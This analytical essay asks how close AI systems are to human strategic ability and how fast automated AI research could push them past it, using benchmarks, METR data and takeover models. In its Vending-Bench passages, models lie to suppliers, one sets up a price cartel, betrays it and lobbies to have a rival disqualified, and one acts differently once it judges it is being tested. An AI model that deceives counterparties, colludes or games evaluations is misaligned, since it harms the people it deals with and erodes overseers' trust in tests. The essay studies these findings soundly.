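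Nuclear war was possible long before modern AI, so only the risk that AI adds counts against the lower bound. Suppose automation raised the yearly chance of a major nuclear war from 1% to 1.2%, and one such war in twenty led to a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. AI would then add an existential risk of 0.01% a year, or about 0.1% over a decade. That would make the strict reading false, but by itself it would hardly affect the weak reading.

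## How close AI systems are to human strategic ability

The risk that could build up before strategic parity depends partly on how far away parity is. No single test covers everything Weinstein-Raun means by strategic capacity, but researchers have tested parts of it, such as prediction, persuasion, bargaining, running a small business and finishing long projects. They usually compare AI with individual people or other AI, and hardly ever with the companies, ministries and armies that Weinstein-Raun's definition uses as its standard.

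### Predicting events and people

Forecasting contests give the cleanest measure of how well someone models the world. Entrants give each event a probability, and their score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

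ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Leading models had already overtaken the general public. GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap is probably smaller now and may have closed.

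Even an AI that clearly beat superforecasters would have shown only part of the predictive ability a strategist needs. A guess about next month's interest rate doesn't change the rate, but generals and negotiators have to predict how other people will respond to their moves, often while those people are trying to mislead them. Strategists also have to work out which questions are worth asking.

Models seem weaker at this kind of open-ended judgement. METR included some tasks of this sort in its November 2026 evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which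 works well for code and mathematics. It may take years to learn whether a strategic decision was right, and people may still disagree afterwards.

### Persuasion and bargaining

AI can already match or beat ordinary people at changing someone's mind in a short conversation. In a 2025 experiment with 900 participants, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without that information, it did about as well as a human. Another 2025 experiment, led by Philipp Schoenegger, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at persuading people to choose particular quiz answers, right or wrong, than humans who earned a bonus for success.

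Both experiments used models that are now old, so they probably understate what AI can do. But the task was easy, because a stranger loses little by changing an answer after ten minutes of chat, whereas a minister who changes sides may lose a career. Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray them, comes closer to politics, and Meta's Cicero system ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. But the rules of the game specify who the players are and what each needs to win, so Cicero did not have to work this out.

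*Vending-Bench 2* tests bargaining over a longer period. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. The model has to find suppliers, haggle with them by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can.

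Models often bargain by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it wrote to a competitor as though it were already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

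The trick worked on a simulated supplier. A real supplier might call the old distributor or warn others, and a reputation for lying could cost the buyer far more over several years than the trick saved on one order.

Andon Labs also runs games in which several models manage machines at the same location. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes one from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when each bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price the next day, Sol complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, but the management never intervened.

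A made-up example shows how Sol's move could be profitable. Suppose three machines sell 90 bottles a day in total, split equally if their prices match. Otherwise, the cheapest machine makes every sale. Keeping the agreement earns each machine 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. Undercutting by a cent earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, which is $38.10 more on the first day. If the others then start a price war that wipes out everybody's profit, the cheater loses $19.50 a day, and its gain is gone within two days. Opus only matched the new price, so the penalty for cheating was small.

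Lasting coalitions depend on partners staying loyal when they could gain by leaving, and the models in that series were bad at this. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. Andon Labs' researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the games provide individual observations more than firm comparisons between models. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time. This change between versions suggests that a model's record in these games reflects its willingness as well as its ability.

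### Running a business

Making money over a year takes planning and patiently gathering resources, the last item on Weinstein-Raun's list. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led the solo version of Vending-Bench 2 with an average final balance of just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models work at a steady rate through the whole simulated year and are good at finding low prices.

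Newer and generally stronger models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor's $11,182, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the next Fable model, 5.2, came twelfth in November. It identified the situation as a test and recalled details from a paper about the test. It treated a supplier going out of business as a trap and its trading partners as possibly fake. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

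Fable 5.2 was partly right, because the test's designers do make suppliers cheat and go bankrupt. But real suppliers also cheat and go bankrupt, and a good manager would have bought in bulk from several of them. The low score could mean that the model is poor at business or that it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. If the second explanation is correct, simulations may underestimate the strategic ability of the models that are best at recognizing tests.

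Tests with real money avoid some of this uncertainty. In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put one Claude agent in charge of a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with another as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives newer models more freedom. They think up their own businesses, such as same-day funeral programmes and quick translation, and compete to earn the most profit from real customers. On 5 December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, between $18 and $503 each. They had made 12 sales in total, and ten had sold nothing.

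These standings are early, and many businesses founded by people lose money at first too. The results also lack the obvious comparison, which is human founders who started with the same budget. Still, an agent that could match a capable company would presumably find a few paying customers easily.

### Long projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete, real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

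That is very fast progress for 13 months, but in freelance work somebody else has already decided what needs doing. A strategist is more like the client, who chooses the project, decides whom to trust with it and changes the plan when circumstances change. One system can be better than another at the first kind of work and worse at the second. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, but Astra had the best record at running a vending machine and Fable came twelfth.

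METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

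A simple curve of this type gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task, 80% of the time on a task of just under seven hours, and 10% of the time on a task of 243 hours, or about six working weeks.

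The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not the agent, which usually finishes much faster. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, because METR's tasks come without the background knowledge that an employee builds up. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, as when fixing one fault in a program reveals the next, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

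In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

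The exact horizons are uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR then had. METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

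The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other. Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR's method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

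For strategic ability, the choice of tasks matters more than these errors. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own published list of differences between its original tasks and real work. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. Nobody else is involved, so the agent never has to cooperate or compete. Few tasks require it to ration a scarce resource, and in few do mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong, since writing software is valuable work. But strategy is difficult mostly because it involves other people, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences.

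METR found similar exponential growth in horizons for other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for strategic work were a hundredth of the horizon for software, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to a strategic horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons even for the companies' own research, because real projects are messier than test tasks.

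Weinstein-Raun's list requires planning over years. A 27-hour horizon is about three and a half working days for one person, and the relevant comparison is with a whole staff. A model can write a plan that extends beyond its horizon, as a new employee can write a ten-year plan, but the model has to keep correcting the plan as people react to it.

### Hacking contests and war games

Hacking contests pit AI directly against human teams. Palisade Research chose cybersecurity for its studies of "strategic capabilities" because the field lets it measure how well agents do against competitors. In capture-the-flag contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. In a live contest Palisade ran with the training company Hack The Box, AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges, level with the top human teams. OpenAI's GPT-5 later finished 25th overall in an evaluation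 on elite contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models have found flaws in widely used cryptography, so today's systems would probably place higher. But teams in these contests usually race to solve the same fixed puzzles and never attack each other, whereas a real defender can respond by disconnecting the network or calling the police. Palisade has therefore chosen self-replication as its next main subject. To spread by itself, a model would have to obtain computing power, or the money to rent it, despite defences against automated programs and competition for the same resources. That is closer to strategic action in Weinstein-Raun's sense, because the model has to acquire what it needs despite opposition. AI agents have also acted outside their permitted bounds in real incidents, one of which METR investigated in 2026.

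War games come closest to the work of generals and presidents. Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the RAND think tank, imagines governments that rely on AI to compete with rivals who do the same in the book chapter *AI as Strategist*. Mazarr gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios, had them react to one another's moves, and discussed the lessons with them.

The models played fast and aggressively, and the exercises suggested a future in which AI agents make dozens of moves a day to probe for an advantage. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could get drawn into exchanges that led towards conflict. Mazarr worries that events would move so fast that leaders might be afraid to step in and would end up as helpless observers. He doubts that they would ever hand over strategy completely, but notes evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let AI do their thinking when a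 problem is tiring and uncertain.

Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from a few scenarios and models. It also can't show how close the models are to human strategists, because nobody put experienced officials through the same scenarios or scored how well each side had served its country's interests. Escalating despite knowing the danger looks like poor strategy, but human governments have done it too.

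People have weaknesses in a crisis too. In a review of the book that includes Mazarr's chapter, Alnajar describes a chapter by Jacquelyn Schneider that draws on experiments and war games. Schneider finds that anger and overconfidence are much more likely than fear to lead to a first strike. Staying calm might not give an AI an advantage, because the models in Mazarr's exercises could still drift towards war.

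Mazarr's exercises matter for the lower bound even if the models were mediocre strategists, because military competition could put AI in charge of such moves before it judges as well as human officials do.

### What a test of parity would need

To show that an agent had matched human strategic ability, a test would at least have to run for years, compare the agent with capable human groups that have similar resources, and take place in the real world, where opponents have something to lose. Existing tests have some of these features, but none has all three.

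| Test | Duration | Human comparison | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Until each event is settled | Superforecasters | None for the people the forecasts concern |
| Persuasion experiments | Minutes | Individuals | Very small |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | None in the rankings | None |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Under way since late 2026 | None in the standings | Small sums of real money |
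| Remote Labor Index | One project | Individual professionals | Real projects, but no opponent |
| METR time horizons | Up to a few days of human work | Skilled individuals | None |
| Hacking contests | One contest | Strong teams | Ranking only |
| War games with AI | A few scenarios | None | None |

A test with all three features would be slow and possibly dangerous. To find out whether an agent could outmanoeuvre a large company over five years, researchers would have to give it a large company's money and staff and let it compete for five years. The model would be long out of date by the time the result came in. The experiment would also create the situation that Weinstein-Raun fears, unless the researchers could enforce limits on an agent whose abilities they did not yet know.

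Strategic parity with humans will probably show up first in ordinary business. If companies run by AI took customers from established competitors year after year, in several industries, that would be better evidence than any simulation. This evidence might come late, because an agent could reach human-level skill before anybody trusted it with a large budget. The loss-making shops in Make Me a Million-Bench suggest that AI running a business with little human help is still well below human level. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have an interest in improving their models' commercial judgement, and the best Vending-Bench balance nearly doubled between February and September.

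### Whether anybody is watching for the threshold

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that people do not seem to be paying attention to a threshold like human-level strategic ability, even though it matters far more than the ones they do watch. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that trigger extra precautions, largely confirm that such a threshold gets little attention.

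When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after Weinstein-Raun's post appeared, it chose to track biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy only as a research area and stopped tracking persuasion. Autonomy and persuasion, both concerns of Weinstein-Raun's, became less prominent in the framework as a result.

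In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Harmful manipulation here means the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework also covers reasoning that would let a model undermine human control. Both abilities are part of strategic capacity, but a model could reach either threshold without being able to run an organisation for a year.

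Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, in addition to those for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that AI has already crossed that threshold. Weinstein-Raun treats research ability and strategic ability as separate, so crossing it would be a warning about how fast strategic ability might improve, not a sign that it had reached human level.

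Researchers had named many of the relevant abilities before Weinstein-Raun complained. *TakeOverBench*, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover, takes its list of dangerous abilities from a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. The list includes persuasion and manipulation, political strategy and long-horizon planning, which together cover much of Weinstein-Raun's definition. In one of the site's four takeover scenarios, AI systems in powerful positions collude, which requires long-horizon planning, political strategy and awareness of their own situation.

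TakeOverBench tracks these abilities separately and warns that some benchmark scores may not reflect the danger they are meant to represent. Separate scores could also fail to show when an AI reaches human-level strategic ability. An agent might be excellent at persuasion and planning but unable to combine them. Another might be slightly below the human level on every measure but make up for it by working faster.

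Work on loss of control focuses more on the resources and authority that count towards an agent's strategic level. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort possible events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control can do great damage and may be very costly to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction, and is the only kind that is clearly existential.

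The scale describes outcomes, and Stix and colleagues deliberately don't specify which abilities would lead to each one. They note that some other definitions of loss of control require superintelligence or AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Because the role of abilities is so uncertain, Stix and colleagues recommend that governments and companies watch where an AI works, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. An agent in a power company's control room deserves more caution than the same model in a bookshop. They expect society to eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

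This is close to counting resources as part of strategic capacity, and resources are easier to monitor than skill. A company may not know how good its agents are at strategy, but it can record how much money they control, how many people they direct and which decisions they make without approval.

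## How fast AI could pass the human level in strategy

An AI agent that had only just reached human-level strategy would be like one more capable organisation among many. How soon it became more dangerous would depend on how fast it or its successors improved. Many people who expect danger to follow quickly think so because AI is beginning to do the research that improves AI.

### The feedback loop

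When people do AI research, a developer has to hire more of them to expand its research workforce. When AI does the research, each improvement in AI also improves the workforce, which can then make the next improvement sooner. This could lead to very rapid progress, called an intelligence explosion. It isn't inevitable, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the research gets harder faster than the workforce improves, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

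Early estimates of the speed varied widely. Yudkowsky argued in 2013, from evidence such as chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, that an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds". A year later, Bostrom was unsure how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence, but thought days or weeks plausible. Davidson and Houlden use data from modern machine learning in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and expect a slower but still dramatic explosion.

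### A model of the explosion

Davidson and Houlden start from the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies its research labour by 900. They assume the company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so AI can improve only through better software, which here means everything except computing power, including algorithms and training data.

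Software "doubles" when it improves enough that twice as many copies of the AI could run on the same machines. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and has produced half of all AI progress, and that growth in computing power has produced the other half. On these assumptions, software doubles four times a year, and a year of ordinary AI progress is equivalent to eight software doublings.

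Davidson and Houlden estimate that handing software research to AI would at first speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Their simple economic model gives 15. In that model, thinking 30 times as fast makes research about 5.5 times as fast, because experiments still limit it. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, and they note that weaker AI may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

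After the initial jump, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The best data come from image recognition, where r was about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 4 because better training also makes AI more capable and because techniques applied after training add further gains. They then cut it to 1.7 because computing power would no longer be growing, and to 1.2 because improvements get harder to find. Each adjustment involves a lot of guesswork and changes the estimate by at least 0.5, while the final estimate is only 0.2 above 1. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

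Software can't improve forever, so the model also includes a limit. A human brain does roughly 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, while Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matches human learning. It could also become more efficient than the brain, since people see little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time learning things unrelated to their work. Overall, Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit is 6 to 16 years of ordinary AI progress away, and they call this one of the largest uncertainties in the model.

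The formula for the time each doubling takes is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much extra researchers help. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit.

The table compares returns of 2 and 0.5, both within the range that Davidson and Houlden consider. In each case the initial speed-up is 8, p is 0.3, and the limit is 80 doublings away, equal to ten years of ordinary progress.

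| | r starts at 2 | r starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 11 days | 11 days |
| Fifth doubling | 8 days | 27 days |
| Tenth doubling | 5 days | 3 months |
| 24th doubling | under 2 days | 19 years |
| Total for 24 doublings (three years of ordinary progress) | under 4 months | about 66 years |

With returns of 2, each doubling at first takes about 90% as long as the one before. With returns of 0.5, it takes 23% longer, and after ten months software is improving no faster than it did when people were doing the research. (In reality, growth in computing power would keep AI improving after that.)

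Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. They found about a 40% chance that it would fit three years of progress into four months. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

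### Computing power and the time experiments take

AI researchers learn what works by training models, and 900 times as much research labour would have to share the same computers. How much that matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, thinking can replace experiments without limit, though with diminishing returns. If every advance needed a fixed amount of computing power, and the company was already using all it had, the extra labour would produce no additional advances.

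They reply that better researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully, make fewer mistakes and stop failed ones early. AI researchers surveyed by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario expected to work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That is some evidence that thought can replace some experiments, but the automated researchers would face a far larger cut than tenfold.

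A related objection is that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the largest training runs. Davidson and Houlden answer that software has improved even though companies have never been able to run many experiments of that size. Computing power has grown, but so has the size of the largest runs.

Training a new AI system can also take months, so a company could not train one for every doubling when doublings take two days. In a variant of the model, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one remains about 57%. Another variant lets AI speed up research gradually before full automation, which uses up some of the easy improvements early. It gives 59% for three years and 32% for ten, but it also starts from higher returns and a more distant limit.

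Erdil and Barnett doubt that such an explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient, which is only around a year of ordinary progress on Davidson and Houlden's scale. The model also leaves out deliberate delays, such as pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or take legal advice. But computing power would probably keep growing, which would make progress faster than the model predicts.

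### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI does much more of the research at leading AI companies than it did at the start of 2026, but it has not yet replaced the researchers at any of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

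Choosing what to research is still mostly a human job. According to Infobae, when researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had found key insights. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site iXBT, quotes a researcher who still felt better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure this would last.

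METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much the company's use of AI speeds up the improvement of its models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but described that figure as very uncertain.

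Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher number, estimating in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticised such surveys in May in its review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026), citing small samples and earlier research showing that people judge their own speed-ups badly.

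Both numbers could still be roughly right. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more …* explains that when most of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. If AI made half of a company's work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other half, the work overall would go only about 1.85 times as fast. The other half would then offer the largest further gains, and would also be the hardest to speed up.

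METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI from improving over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

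OpenAI's measurements suggest a smaller change. According to the iXBT article, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is therefore 17% faster, although the two figures cover overlapping periods and don't measure exactly the same thing.

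OpenAI has also published its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the fall in 2026 as a steep acceleration.

This is strong evidence of faster progress, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the recent fall looks steep partly because it follows an unusually slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions but doubts Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

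Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power spent on each answer. Three of Epoch's four measures showed the acceleration. The fourth, which did not, tests models in an unusual setting that developers had not been training for.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to make AI training faster, tests AI as a researcher more directly. Volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to speed up an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. People had spent roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain, and above a budget of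 $3,300 none of the models was cheaper than people. Newer models would probably do better, but the contest shows how quickly returns can fall once the easy improvements are gone, which is what low values of r mean.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses evidence like this to forecast dates. In its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then research during 2027. In December 2025, the group moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, and its leader, Kokotajlo, wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

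In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" then moved closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

The largest change came five days after METR's report on Anthropic, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They take the report to mean that AI is making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Under their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They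 also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods support the 2027 date. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, gives the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But the methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on Anthropic's data, and METR's report influenced the authors more than anything else.

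Naam's data point towards later dates. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that agents could complete with an 80% success rate in OpenAI's everyday work grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

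### Whether better research produces better strategy

All these forecasts are about AI research or expert work in general. Davidson and Houlden's model represents capability as a single number for how good AI is at AI research. A thousandfold increase in that number might make AI a brilliant strategist or only a much better engineer.

One reason to doubt the link is that a very fast research loop would have to learn about people "off-policy", from records instead of live contact. Weinstein-Raun raised this objection but did not find it convincing. A record of a negotiation contains what each side said and what happened next, but not what would have happened if one side had made a different offer. It may also leave out what the participants were hiding. And people may learn how a new strategist bargains and respond in ways that no record could contain.

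Gaining real-world experience is also slow. An AI system can try a thousand versions of a program overnight, but a plan to win over a ministry might take two years to succeed or fail, and a faster computer won't shorten that time.

The time AI takes to go from human-level to superhuman strategy could depend heavily on how much live experience with people it needs. Let A be the years this step would take at the ordinary pace of AI progress, s the factor by which automation speeds up that progress, and E the years of live experience that can't be compressed. If the research and the experience have to happen one after the other, the total time is A/s + E. If A is three years and s is ten, the total is about five months when E is one month, but more than three years when E is three years.

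Written records are the best reason to think that AI could become strategically superhuman without much live contact. They include centuries of diplomacy, lawsuits, business letters, memoirs and election campaigns. To predict what people write, a model has to learn a good deal about what they want and believe. OpenAI points out that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear as its models got better at predicting text. For example, models with a loss of about 0.76 began solving major open problems in mathematics. Strategic ability could appear unplanned too, although a computer can't check a strategy immediately, as it can a proof.

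Simulations can provide the interaction that records lack, with AI systems playing presidents, rivals and voters through millions of crises. Simulation worked for chess and Go because the simulated game was the real game. But simulated voters are only as realistic as the AI's existing understanding of people, and a strategist trained against them could learn to exploit the ways they differ from real voters. The supplier that matched invented prices in Vending-Bench may have been an example of such an error. A company would need data from real people to find and correct these errors.

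AI companies have a great deal of data on how people behave, because more than a billion people use AI. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 40,000 people for each version of a message to detect a change in its success rate from 50% to 51%. With ten million suitable conversations a day, it could run about 125 tests daily, each comparing two versions. AI agents that work inside businesses also see how people haggle, delegate and argue over several months.

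This considerably weakens the off-policy objection for persuasion and for predicting individuals, but less so for the rare, high-stakes decisions that most distinguish great strategists. Ten million short conversations cannot substitute for a war or a hostile takeover, and users who know they are talking to a chatbot may behave differently from opponents with something to lose.

People don't get much practice at wars or hostile takeovers either. A general may fight in two wars and a chief executive may run three companies, and both learn the rest from books, colleagues and ordinary life. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If automated research found ways for AI to learn as much from as little, AI might need only a few months of work inside real organisations. This is the most direct way that faster AI research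 could produce better strategists, because it would reduce the experience they need instead of speeding it up.

Research also exercises some strategic skills. An AI that ran a laboratory would have to divide a limited budget, delegate work to thousands of other agents and keep a plan going after setbacks. But its subordinates would be copies of itself or similar systems, and nobody would be trying to defeat it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, as of August, OpenAI's agents still rarely did high-level planning.

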